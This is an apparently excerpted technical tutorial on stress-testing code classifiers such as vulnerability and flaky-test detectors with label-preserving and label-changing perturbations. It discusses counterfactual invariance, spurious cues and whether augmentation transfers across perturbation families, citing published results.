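1. Run the original inputs through the perturbation tool with the edits switched off, and score them one at a time. If the clean score changes, fix the processing before going further.
2. Recalculate the drop using only inputs that fit within the limit both before and after the edit.
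3. Compare AUC and the best F1 before and after. If AUC is nearly unchanged and a threshold chosen on separate perturbed examples restores F1, the drop comes mainly from the threshold.
4. For inserted code, repeat the test with several fillers of the same length. For renaming, compare placeholders with natural names, and rename an equal number of variables that shouldn't matter.
5. If the cue still causes a larger drop than these controls, replace it with one typical of another class and check whether the predictions move towards that class.

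## What a drop, or its absence, shows about spurious cues

Once a tester has ruled out other causes, such as truncation or a shifted threshold, a drop means that the classifier depends on something the perturbation changed, which may not be a spurious cue. If the score doesn't drop, the classifier may still rely on cues that the perturbation didn't change. Causal inference, the study of what would happen if one thing changed and everything else stayed the same, gives a precise way to state what a stress test can and can't establish.

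### Counterfactual invariance

In 2021, Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined what it would mean for a classifier to pass every stress test of a given kind. Let *X* be the input, *Y* the label and *Z* a property that should not affect the prediction, such as the choice of variable names. *X*(*z*) is the input that would have existed if *Z* had taken the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if, for all values *z* and *z*′ and apart from cases with probability zero:

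*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

Invariance is much stricter than the rule *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) from the first section, though the two look similar. A perturbation produces one alternative version of an input, such as the same function with placeholder names, while invariance covers every set of names the programmer could have chosen. A single changed prediction refutes invariance, but no finite number of unchanged predictions can prove it.

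An ordinary dataset contains only one version of each input, so nobody can use it to check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead worked out the pattern that an invariant classifier's predictions must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the reverse.

### Why the direction of cause matters

A film critic forms an opinion and then writes a review, so the star rating causes the text. Let *Z* be the film's genre. A classifier that ignores genre may still predict more high ratings for one genre than another, because the ratings themselves may differ. But among films with the same rating, its predictions can't depend on genre:

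*f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "given".

Votes on whether a product review is helpful work the other way, because readers vote after reading the text. Let *Z* be the review's sentiment. Books may get more favourable reviews than other products, and book buyers may also be more generous with their votes, which links sentiment to votes even if sentiment doesn't influence readers. In this case, the predictions of an invariant classifier must be independent of sentiment overall:

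*f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*

Predictions can still depend on sentiment among reviews with the same label, as an invented example shows. A first classifier predicts every film rating correctly, and 70% of the romances and 30% of the comedies have positive ratings. A second classifier predicts "helpful" for every detailed product review. Half of the reviews are detailed, whatever their sentiment, and all the detailed ones get votes. Short reviews get votes only if they are about books, and 60% of the favourable short reviews and 20% of the unfavourable ones are.

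| Reviews | Predicted "positive" or "helpful", all reviews | Predicted so, among reviews that really are |
|---|---|---|
| Films, romances | 70% | 100% |
| Films, comedies | 30% | 100% |
| Products, favourable | 50% | 62.5% |
| Products, unfavourable | 50% | 83.3% |

Neither classifier uses *Z*, but a tester who compared all the film reviews would conclude that the first uses genre, and a tester who compared only the helpful product reviews would conclude that the second uses sentiment.

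Data collection can also create the link between *Y* and *Z*. If this is the link's only source and the text causes the label, the condition is again *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*, provided that the association is "purely spurious". An association is purely spurious if *Z* and the part of the input that *Z* doesn't affect together contain everything in the input that helps predict the label.

Classifiers of code can fall into either group. In authorship classification, the label causes the input because the programmer writes the code, whereas in vulnerability detection the code largely determines the label. Selection also matters in vulnerability detection, since Devign found its functions by searching commit messages for security-related keywords. A tester using these conditions instead of perturbations therefore has to know a good deal about where the data came from.

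Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it describes groups of predictions. A classifier could meet it while many individual predictions change in ways that cancel out. Editing individual inputs can expose those changes.

### What happened when researchers enforced the conditions

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to predict the scores of Amazon clothing reviews. They gave each review a random value of *Z* and marked the words "the" and "a" to match, for example by replacing "the" with "thexxxxx". They selected reviews so that *Z* matched the score only 30% of the time, which made the marks a usable cue. During training, they penalised the model for violating one of the two conditions.

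The stress test switched the marks in the reviews. Because the score causes the text here, the right condition compares reviews with the same score. Enforcing it reduced prediction flips to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the other condition. Enforcing the other condition with a strong penalty also lowered accuracy. A second test swapped positive and negative adjectives in reviews, which should not affect a prediction of whether the product is clothing. Enforcing the wrong condition in that test made the classifier more sensitive to the swaps.

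In a test of whether passing a stress test matters on new data, classifiers trained without a penalty lost accuracy as the link between sentiment and label weakened and then reversed, and the one that predicted helpfulness fell below chance. Classifiers that came close to meeting the right condition did slightly worse on data like the training set but much better when the link changed.

This is good evidence that relying on a cue can cause failures later, but the researchers changed only the strength of that one link. A new software project also has different libraries, different kinds of flaws and a different share of vulnerable functions, and invariance to names doesn't protect against those differences.

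### From a drop to a dependence

If a perturbation changes only variable names and a deterministic classifier changes its prediction, the names almost certainly affected the prediction. The result doesn't show which names mattered, or whether removing the old names or adding the new ones caused the change.

Risse and Böhme distinguish two possible causes of a drop under any perturbation. The detector may have used a feature that the edit removed, or it may react to a feature that the edit added. Their results for comments suggest the second cause. Removing all comments changed the accuracy of six vulnerability detectors by about 1 point or less, so the detectors hardly needed the original comments. Adding code from the training set as a comment lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

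A drop after adding comments means that the score could fall in a project where such comments are common, or if an attacker added them. It doesn't mean that the original score was inflated.

### Are variable names spurious?

A feature can affect predictions without being spurious. The argument for calling variable names spurious is that they don't affect what the program does, they vary between projects, and an attacker can easily change them.

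But programmers choose names to explain what code is for, and some faults are visible only to a reader who knows that. Take this function:

```java
int max(int a, int b) {
    return a < b ? a : b;
}
```

If a function named `max` returns the smaller of two numbers, a reviewer would call that a bug. If a tester renames the function to `f1`, it becomes a correct function for finding the smaller number. The edit preserves the program's behaviour but removes the only evidence of the fault, so a bug detector is right to change its prediction.

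The disagreement is partly about what the label means. Names are at most indirect evidence if "vulnerable" means that the code can corrupt memory, but they can be some of the best evidence if "buggy" means that the code doesn't do what its author intended. Veitch and colleagues say that analysts have to judge whether a dependence is spurious for a particular use. Their example is using a film's genre to predict sentiment, which may or may not be reasonable.

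Invariance can make a classifier less accurate. Suppose a classifier predicts how helpful a review is. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. A classifier that is invariant to sentiment must ignore the extra detail because sentiment caused it, even if using it would improve predictions on every future dataset. For this reason, not every failed stress test should be treated as a defect.

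### Changing style, names and control flow

In *Broken Promises* (2023), Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues tried to estimate how much of a vulnerability detector's score comes from features like these. They made increasingly drastic changes to the functions in BigVul. First they only reformatted the code in one of four common styles. Next they also removed comments and gave variables random names. The most drastic change, obfuscation, added unneeded statements and function definitions and rewrote numbers in other notations.

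The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions classified correctly. A classifier that ignores its input gets 50%. CodeT5+ and LineVul process code as text, ReVeal and CGIN process it as a graph, and StackLSTM is an older type of network with added memory.

| Detector | Original | Reformatted (Google style) | Renamed, no comments | Obfuscated |
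|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 94.6% | 59.2% | 50.7% | 53.6% |
| LineVul | 93.1% | 59.0% | 50.4% | 52.1% |
| ReVeal | 63.6% | 63.5% | 62.3% | 50.5% |
| CGIN | 61.6% | 63.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| StackLSTM | 62.8% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 50.7% |

Imgrund and colleagues summarise such results as a confounding effect:

*c* = (Σ *P*(*a*) × *M*(*a*) − *M*₀) / *M*₀

Here *M*₀ is the clean score, *M*(*a*) is the score on the perturbed version *a*, and *P*(*a*) is that version's weight. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for versions to which a language model assigns higher probability. So *c* is the weighted average of the relative drops, with the sign reversed. If all nine perturbed versions had equal weight, *c* would be about −43% for CodeT5+ and LineVul and −7% for ReVeal.

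The effect of reformatting is the study's strongest evidence of spurious cues. Reformatting removed about four fifths of CodeT5+'s advantage over chance, even though layout doesn't affect what a C program does and seems unlikely to reveal a memory error. The cue may be the trailing spaces that Bian and colleagues found in BigVul, since formatting tools normally delete them, but Imgrund and colleagues didn't test this.

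The estimate for names is weaker. The researchers concede that renaming also removes information that helps to detect vulnerabilities, so *c* counts the loss of some legitimate evidence as confounding. The changes are also cumulative, and CodeT5+ was only 9 points above chance after reformatting, so renaming could not lower its score much further. To measure the effect of names alone, a tester would have to rename variables in code with its original layout.

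Imgrund and colleagues also tested three versions of LineVul on vulnerabilities from Chromium and Debian. The original version scored 50%, no better than chance. The version trained on uniformly formatted code scored 64%, and the version trained on code already split into tokens scored 55%. The versions that did better on reformatted BigVul code also did better on the new data. Three versions of one detector are a small sample, but here the stress test predicted performance on the new data much better than the clean score of 93% did.

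### What a small drop leaves open

ReVeal looks robust in the first three columns of that table but performs at chance level in the last. A tester who had only reformatted the code and renamed variables would have missed this weakness.

Renaming can't affect a detector that takes only the structure of code as input. Graph-based detectors such as ReVeal and DeepWukong, for example, replace names with symbols like `VAR1`. A small drop under renaming therefore results from how these detectors represent code, and doesn't show whether they recognise vulnerabilities or use other cues.

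Das and colleagues looked for edits that could affect graph-based detectors. They trained five detectors on SARD, a large public collection of programs with known flaws, and added one of two harmless lines at the start of each function. They measured the effect as the change in recall.

| Detector | `printf("");` | `if(0==1) return;` |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | −0.7% | −29.0% |
| ReVeal | −18.4% | −21.4% |
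| DeepDFA | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DeepWukong represents only how statements depend on each other. A dead branch adds a dependence, but an empty print statement does not. DeepDFA represents only how data flows through a function, which neither addition changes. Das and colleagues point out that edits to the data flow, such as adding an intermediate variable to a calculation, might still affect DeepDFA.

They also found a possible source of the cue in SARD, whose creators had repaired flaws in 326 files by putting code behind a condition that is never true, such as `if(5!=5)`. A detector could have learned that such conditions indicate repaired code, and it would then miss real flaws when a tester adds such a condition. But ReVeal reacted similarly on the Devign data, which come from real projects, so SARD's artificial repairs probably aren't the whole explanation.

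Cues can also be redundant. Suppose a flaky-test classifier predicts "flaky" if a test contains either a variable called `sleepTime` or a call to `Thread.sleep`. If a test contains both, removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction, so stress-testing each cue separately would suggest that the classifier uses neither. Removing both would reveal that it depends on them.

### Edits that should change the prediction

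A classifier that always gives the same answer passes every test considered so far. To catch it, the tester needs a label-changing perturbation, a small edit that alters the correct answer. A good classifier should change its prediction after such an edit.

Das and colleagues used both kinds of edit. Their method looks for one of ten types of flaw and then changes the lines that cause it:

```c
// Original: writes 40 bytes into a 10-byte buffer
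char *data = alloca(10);
memcpy(data, source, 40);

// Flaw kept: the buffer is even smaller
char *data = alloca(9);
memcpy(data, source, 40);

// Flaw removed: the buffer is large enough
char *data = alloca(40);
memcpy(data, source, 40);
```

Both edits change a single number, so the size of the edit can't explain a difference in the response. The next table averages the published rates over the types of flaw and adds three hypothetical detectors for comparison.

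| Detector | Prediction kept when the flaw remained | Prediction changed when the flaw was gone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 99% | 28% |
| ReVeal | 99% | 10% |
| DeepDFA | 98% | 11% |
| LineVul | 100% | 0% |
| SySeVR | 94% | 30% |
| Always "vulnerable" | 100% | 0% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% |

On average, the detectors still predicted "vulnerable" after about 84% of the edits that removed the flaw. LineVul gave the same predictions as a detector that calls all these functions vulnerable, yet it would look like the most robust of the five from the first column alone.

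The two rates need to stay separate. Das and colleagues also combine them into a "satisfaction rate", the share of all edits that got the right response. For one group of flaws, four detectors had satisfaction rates of 86% to 87%. One of them, LineVul, never responded to a repair, so its satisfaction rate reflects only the share of edits that kept the flaw.

A classifier's prediction can also change after a repair simply because the code was edited. For functions that free the same memory twice, SySeVR changed 92% of its predictions when the edit removed the flaw, but it also changed 36% when the edit left the flaw in place, so part of its response had nothing to do with the repair.

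*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed contrast sets, which are groups of very similar test examples whose correct answers usually differ. For a sentiment classifier, a tester might change "The plot never gets dull" to "The plot soon gets dull". A classifier that relies on the word "dull" will give both sentences the same label and get one of them wrong.

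### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Real vulnerability repairs are ready-made label-changing edits. Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs by pairing about 13,100 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign with their repaired versions. They tested six detectors trained on the ordinary Devign training data. The middle column gives the average change in accuracy across their label-preserving edits.

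| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary test set | Change under label-preserving edits | Accuracy, VulnPatchPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | −4.3 points | 41.4% |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | −2.2 points | 50.3% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | −1.5 points | 34.2% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | −3.4 points | 29.4% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | −1.7 points | 52.7% |
| PLBart | 63.3% | −2.1 points | 52.4% |

The average loss under label-preserving edits was only 2.5 points, which many testers would call robust. Average accuracy on the pairs was 43.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. GraphCodeBERT had the smallest loss of the six models in the middle column but the second-worst result on the pairs, so its stability was not evidence that it detected the flaw.

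Accuracy well below 50% means a detector flagged repaired functions more often than vulnerable ones. A tendency to flag longer functions, described in the previous section, would have this effect.

Wrong labels lower these scores, but not by enough to explain them. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the functions labelled vulnerable, 68 contained a flaw, 23 did not, and they couldn't decide about the other 9. If neither version in a pair has a flaw, a perfect detector calls both safe and is marked wrong on one of them. Even if all 9 undecided functions had no flaw, making 32 such pairs in 100, a perfect detector would still score 84%.

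The detectors did somewhat better when trained on such pairs, with accuracies of 57% to 62%. So the two versions differ in ways a detector can learn, but the detectors didn't learn these differences from ordinary training.

More recent language models do better than this in one respect. Cichoń and Dmitruk divided the results for each pair into four outcomes. This table shows four of the models on a combined set of 1,000 pairs:

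| Model | Flagged only the vulnerable version | Flagged both | Flagged neither | Flagged only the repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |
| Coin flip | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A coin flip would match the best of these models on the first column alone. Subtracting the last column from the first gives a net score that corrects for this. A model that flags every function with the same probability *p* gets *p*(1 − *p*) in both columns, so its net score is zero whatever *p* is. Grok 4.3 has a net score of 21.7 points and GPT-5.2 has 9.2. Of the 68 models in the study, 37 had a net score statistically indistinguishable from zero.

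When Claude Opus 4.8 gave the two versions different answers, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 65% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The stronger models therefore detect some repairs. They fail mainly because the repair rarely changes their answer, which depends mostly on the code that both versions share.

### When the input does not determine the label

All these tests assume that a good classifier could determine the right answer from its input, which isn't true of the 151 vulnerable functions mentioned in the first section. Risse and colleagues found that 43% to 52% of the flaws in each dataset depended on what another function does, and 40% to 47% on the arguments that callers pass in. For example, one function in BigVul crashes if a certain argument is null, but every caller might check for that first.

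Flaky tests have a similar problem. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, two reviewers read 50 flaky tests and rated how likely a skilled Java developer would be to recognise each as flaky, from 1 (very likely) to 5 (very unlikely). Their ratings averaged 3.08 and 3.14. Tests that developers had fixed by changing an assertion averaged 2.2. Those fixed by resetting a variable were harder to recognise, averaging 3.9, often because the code that changed the variable was elsewhere.

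Three language models also did poorly on such tests. The best Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.27 on one dataset and 0.17 on the other. Yet the reported F1 scores of earlier classifiers on the first dataset were above 90%. In one project, the line mentioned in the first section, `iterations = 0`, is enough for an F1 of 96%. In four others, a published classifier had an F1 above 90% without recognising any non-flaky tests.

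If the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, a very high score is a warning sign of spurious cues or a flawed evaluation, even without a perturbation test. But the code may still contain some evidence about the answer. For example, a function that divides by an unchecked argument is more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks the argument first.

Cichoń and Dmitruk found some support for this. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activations of language models. In pairs of nearly equal length, the probe ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. The probe did little better than chance when the repair had removed code, so it may have learned what repairs usually look like rather than what makes code unsafe. Nobody has measured how well people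 do on these pairs, so it is unclear how high a classifier could score using only legitimate evidence.

Missing context also changes what a stress test means. Consider this function:

```c
int average(int total, int nonzero_count) {
    return total / nonzero_count;
}
```

The second parameter's name suggests that callers never pass in a zero. A reader who can't see the callers should take that into account and be more suspicious if the parameter is renamed `VAR_1`. If the classifier could read the callers, the name would add little. The same reliance on names can therefore be reasonable in a classifier that receives one function but a fault in one that receives the whole program.

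Label-changing tests also have a limit when the classifier sees only one function. A developer can repair `average` by adding a check to its caller, leaving the function unchanged. The correct label then changes but the input doesn't, so no classifier of single functions can get both versions right. Giving the classifier the relevant surrounding code solves this problem, and the flaky-test researchers found in preliminary trials that it can improve predictions. The tester then has to edit that code too, for example by renaming a function everywhere it is called.

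## Whether training on perturbed examples removes the dependence

When a stress test shows that a classifier relies on a spurious cue, developers usually retrain it on examples altered by label-preserving perturbations, with the labels unchanged. This is a form of data augmentation. If "sleep" then appears in stable tests as often as in flaky ones, the word no longer helps to predict the label, and training should give it less weight.

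Training on perturbed examples normally makes the drop smaller, either because the classifier now ignores the cue or because it has learned to recognise the perturbation. Suppose the developer of the toy flaky-test classifier adds `if (false) { int sleep = 0; }` to half of the training tests in each class. The retrained classifier might learn the rule "predict flaky if 'sleep' occurs outside an `if (false)` block". It would still score 85% on the original tests, and the same with the dead branch in every test, so its drop would be zero. But if a tester instead added an unused variable named `sleep` to every test, outside any `if (false)` block, the classifier would label every test flaky and its accuracy would fall to 20%, as before retraining.

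Telling the two apart takes a held-out perturbation, one that the tester uses but the developer kept out of training.

### Training with one perturbation and testing with another

Risse and Böhme turned this idea into a procedure for vulnerability detectors, which they call Algorithm 1:

1. Train a detector on the original training set and score it on the original test set.
2. Apply a perturbation *k* to the test set and score the same detector again.
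3. Apply *k* to the training set as well, train a new detector on it, and score that detector on the test set perturbed by *k*.
4. Score the new detector on test sets perturbed by each of the other perturbations *j*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every perturbation and average the results.

Write *S*(*a*, *b*) for the score of a detector trained on data with perturbation *a* and tested on data with perturbation *b*, where 0 means no perturbation. The three averages are:

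test only = mean over *k* of *S*(0, *k*) − *S*(0, 0)

same = mean over *k* of *S*(*k*, *k*) − *S*(0, 0)

different = mean over all pairs with *j* ≠ *k* of *S*(*k*, *j*) − *S*(0, 0)

The study used 11 perturbations, so these averages cover 11, 11 and 110 results for each detector and dataset. Ten perturbations each make one kind of edit, such as renaming parameters, inserting code that never runs, adding or removing comments, or moving a function's body into a second function. The eleventh picks one of the ten at random for each function. Risse and Böhme ran the procedure on six detectors and two datasets, Devign and VulDeePecker. VulDeePecker is a collection of C and C++ code in which the flaws are mainly buffer and resource-management errors. The table gives the changes in accuracy for Devign and in F1 for VulDeePecker, both in percentage points.

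| Detector | Devign: test only | Same | Different | VulDeePecker: test only | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | −4.3 | −1.1 | −5.0 | −2.8 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| CoTexT | −2.2 | −1.4 | −3.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 | −9.3 | −0.6 | −9.1 |
| CodeBERT | −3.4 | 0.0 | −4.0 | −4.5 | −0.7 | −8.2 |
| VulBERTa | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −8.2 | −0.9 | −7.3 |
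| PLBart | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −3.5 |
| Published average | −2.5 | −0.7 | −3.2 | −4.3 | −0.8 | −5.9 |

Training on the same perturbation restored 69.0% of the lost score on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different perturbation increased the loss, on average, by a further 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker.

### What the percentages are relative to

Each percentage is a share of the detector's own test-only loss, averaged over the six detectors. UniXcoder, for example, lost 4.3 points on Devign. Training on the same perturbation cut the loss to 1.1 points, restoring 74% of it, while training on a different one raised it to 5.0, a further decrease of 16%. A "77.5% decrease" therefore means an average extra loss equal to 77.5% of the test-only loss, not a 77.5% fall in F1. In points, the average extra loss was 0.7 on Devign and 1.6 on VulDeePecker.

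Averaging these ratios also gives a lot of weight to detectors that lost very little. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker grew by only 1.4 points, but that is roughly 200% of its original loss. GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa had the largest losses on that dataset, and both did slightly better after training on a different perturbation. Summing the losses before dividing gives a further decrease of about a quarter on Devign and a third on VulDeePecker. The results are good evidence that the benefit didn't transfer, but weaker evidence that the training did serious harm.

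All three averages use the ordinary detector's clean score as their baseline, so the loss in the "different" column has two parts:

*S*(0, 0) − *S*(*k*, *j*) = [*S*(0, 0) − *S*(*k*, 0)] + [*S*(*k*, 0) − *S*(*k*, *j*)]

The first bracket is the drop in clean score from training on perturbed code, and the second is the retrained detector's own drop under the new perturbation. Algorithm 1 gives only their sum. In an appendix, Risse and Böhme measured the second part separately and found drops very similar to those of the ordinary detectors, so the extra loss probably comes from a lower clean score.

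Risse and Böhme's design may understate what augmentation can do. They replaced every training function with its perturbed version, so the detectors were retrained without the original code, and most of them on only one kind of edit. In a separate test on Devign, they altered each training function with a perturbation chosen at random from the nine basic ones not used for testing. This restored part of the lost accuracy, though less than training on the test perturbation itself. Variety in training seems to help, but some of the nine closely resembled the one left out, since two of the ten basic perturbations insert comments, for example.

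### How different the test perturbation must be

Earlier studies of code models had trained on one method of renaming variables, tested on another, and reported improvements. Risse and Böhme point out that both methods still rename identifiers. These tests therefore withheld one renaming method from training, but not renaming as a whole.

Research on images offers a way to measure the distance. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained image classifiers with 512 combinations of simple edits and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption. They described each edit by the average change it causes in the internal features of a neural network, written *f*. The distance from a set of training edits *A* to a corruption *c* is the distance to the nearest member of the set:

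*d* = min over *a* in *A* of ‖*f*(*a*) − mean *f*(*c*)‖

For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6. A test edit can have a different name from the training edits and still resemble them. In one experiment, training on overlaid copies of shifted images improved accuracy on motion blur, although no training image had been blurred, because the overlaid copies look blurred. When Mintun and colleagues chose new corruptions that were far from the old ones, augmentation methods designed for robustness did much worse, although some still beat ordinary training.

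They also varied the share of training images that contained one type of noise. The error on that noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. To hold out a perturbation, a developer therefore has to remove every training example that resembles it, because a classifier may be able to learn from just a handful.

*NeuroFlake* falls well short of this standard. Its example of a training edit is `if(false) { Thread.sleep(100); }`, and its example of an "unseen" test edit is `while(false) { Thread.sleep(100); }`, which differs only in the keyword. The paper's list of training edits even includes `while(false)` blocks, so the classifier may have trained on the test construction itself. The classifier's small drop is therefore weak evidence that it ignores dead code in general.

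Hooda and colleagues came closer to holding out whole families of perturbations. They retrained two versions of a CodeBERT clone detector on the four common types of perturbation in their search, one with ReCode's implementations and the other with Gemini's. Each training program had a 50% probability of being altered. They then searched for damaging edits with each set of implementations and with Gemini's 20 new types.

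The detector trained on ReCode's edits improved mainly against those edits, with minor gains elsewhere. Training on Gemini's stronger versions helped against both implementations of the four types, but only slightly against the 20 new types. That slight gain is less impressive because the new types overlap with the training edits, as they also alter variable names and control flow. But searching for the worst case is a severe test, and the average case might have improved more.

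### Has transfer improved since?

Little work from 2025 and 2026 tests transfer between perturbation families, so there is no good evidence that transfer has improved. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, trained code-writing models on task descriptions with typing errors, synonyms or changed tenses. When they trained a model on a single kind of edit, they tested it only on edits at the same level (characters, words or sentences). *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) retrains models on examples that combine structural edits with renaming, so neither family is left out of training. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026), a study of models that compare compiled programs, leaves a systematic study of such training to future work.

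Even when a careful split keeps the test perturbations out of training, they may closely resemble the training ones. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2025) sorts 30 image edits into six families and divides each family between training, validation and testing. Pepper noise (black dots) is in the training set, for example, and salt noise (white dots) is in the test set. This split tests transfer between similar edits, and testing transfer between families would require keeping all the noise edits for the test set.

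Another approach removes irrelevant code before it reaches the detector, so there is no training perturbation to memorise. *LLMxCPG* (2025) extracts the statements that bear on a possible vulnerability and discards the rest. The paper tests this method with one perturbation from each of Risse and Böhme's four categories. Moving code into a separate function generally reduced performance the most, particularly recall. The method protects only against edits that the extraction step can filter out.

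### Masking topics in biomedical articles

Text classifiers can have the same problem. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that labels medical articles by type, such as "case report" or "randomised controlled trial". These labels depend on how researchers did a study, so the disease or drug involved should rarely matter.

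They tried masking and adversarial training as remedies. In half of the training articles, masking replaces the names of drugs, body parts, disorders, genes, places and bodily functions with markers that give only the category. Adversarial training adds a second classifier, trained to predict an article's subject from the first classifier's internal representation, and adjusts that representation to make the subject harder to predict.

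The main stress test replaced every recognised term in the same six categories with another of the same kind, such as colorectal cancer with bladder cancer. It also deleted, inserted or swapped random words. The table gives micro-F1, which is F1 calculated from the pooled decisions for all labels.

| Training | Clean | Perturbed | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
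| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 0.095 | 14.2% | 25.4% |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 0.067 | 10.0% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 0.095 | 14.2% | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 0.067 | 10.0% | 19.9% |

Combining masking with adversarial training reduced the drop from 0.095 to 0.067, but masking alone reduced it just as much, and adversarial training alone left it unchanged. Even with both, the classifier got a fifth of its originally correct labels wrong.

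The test differed from the training, since one inserted category markers and the other inserted real medical terms. But both changed the same six categories of words, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would withstand changes to other irrelevant features of the input, such as the journal's name or the number of authors.

### The cost on clean inputs

Training on perturbed examples can lower the clean score, which also makes the drop look smaller in points. *NeuroFlake* reports a clean macro-F1 of 69.34% without perturbed training examples and 64.84% with them, a relative loss of 6.5%. The cost varied greatly between classes:

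| Class | Clean F1, ordinary training | Clean F1, perturbed examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a background task | 62.94% | 60.11% |
| Concurrency | 41.51% | 29.09% |
| Dependence on time | 76.92% | 66.67% |
| Unordered collections | 69.70% | 65.82% |
| Dependence on test order | 65.80% | 67.39% |
| Non-flaky | 99.98% | 99.97% |

Without a stress test of the ordinary version, nobody can tell how much the retraining helped. With dead code added, the retrained version scored 59.25%, which is 10.09 points below the ordinary version's clean score. If dead code would have lowered the ordinary version's score by less than that, retraining made the classifier worse on inputs both with and without dead code.

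The training recipe may also have introduced a new cue. NeuroFlake perturbed training examples with a probability of 50%, but raised this to 95% for rare kinds of flaky test. This left about 5% of the rare examples unperturbed, compared with about half of the others, so a classifier could learn that unperturbed code rarely belongs to a rare kind. That would fit the large loss for concurrency, but not the small gain for dependence on test order, which the paper also describes as rare. Perturbing every class equally often avoids the problem.

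Other studies report smaller losses on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues found that training on perturbed descriptions usually reduced the relative drop by about 4–6%, but the share of problems solved on clean descriptions fell by about 1–3% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. In the biomedical study by Ming and colleagues, masking half of the training articles didn't lower the clean score. Masking all of them gave a lower micro-F1 than masking half, on both clean inputs (0.661) and perturbed ones (0.591). This result is another reason to suspect that Risse and Böhme would have got better results by keeping some original functions in the training data.

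A classifier can stop using evidence it needs even when its average performance is unchanged. For a biomedical test article describing a randomised trial on pigs, the ordinary classifier gave the label "veterinary randomised controlled trial" a probability of 0.559. The version with both remedies gave it 0.495 and failed to assign the label. Ming and colleagues attribute the error to adversarial training, which treated words about animals as a topic to ignore, although this label depends on them.

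### A protocol for testing the remedy

In a sound test, developers group perturbations into families by what they change, such as names, dead code, comments or loops. They then train a classifier on unperturbed examples mixed with perturbed ones from all families but one, and repeat this with a different family left out each time. A second classifier, given the same amount of training on unperturbed data, serves as the control. Both classifiers need to be scored on unperturbed and perturbed examples.

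The protocol also needs perturbations that change the correct label, because a classifier can become more stable by responding to less of its input. A vulnerability detector that learns to ignore inserted lines may also ignore the line that repairs a flaw. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) found that several detectors caught at least one vulnerable function for many known vulnerabilities but were much worse at telling vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

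Adding label-changing examples to the training data can lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Risse and Böhme's detectors averaged 55.9% accuracy on the ordinary Devign test set after training on VulnPatchPairs, compared with 65.7% after ordinary training and about 54% for always answering "not vulnerable".

Here is an invented result for one held-out family:

| Test inputs | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, perturbed examples added |
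|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 78% |
| Perturbed, families used in training | 60% | 76% |
| Perturbed, held-out family | 65% | 64% |
| Label-changing edits | 52% | 47% |

The drop shrinks from 20 points to 2 on the families used in training, but only from 15 to 14 on the held-out family, so the classifier has mostly learned the perturbations it trained on. It has also become worse at detecting edits that change the correct answer. If it had stopped relying on the cue, the drop on the held-out family would have shrunk more, with little or no loss in the first and last rows.

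## Stress tests of prompted language models

A general language model can act as a classifier without training for the task. The user describes the task in a prompt, adds the input and reads the label from the model's answer. Xu and colleagues tested four clone detectors that work this way.

A changed answer is harder to interpret from a prompted language model than from a trained classifier. The model may answer the same prompt differently on another run, and a small change in the instructions may affect the answer as much as a change in the code. If the model's training data included the test items, a perturbation may lower the score just by making a memorised item unrecognisable.

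### Differences between identical runs

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model answers an input correctly with probability *p*, exactly one of two independent runs will be correct with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 90%, this happens 18% of the time, even without any perturbation. A tester who compares one run on the original input with one run on the perturbed version would count these differences as prediction flips.

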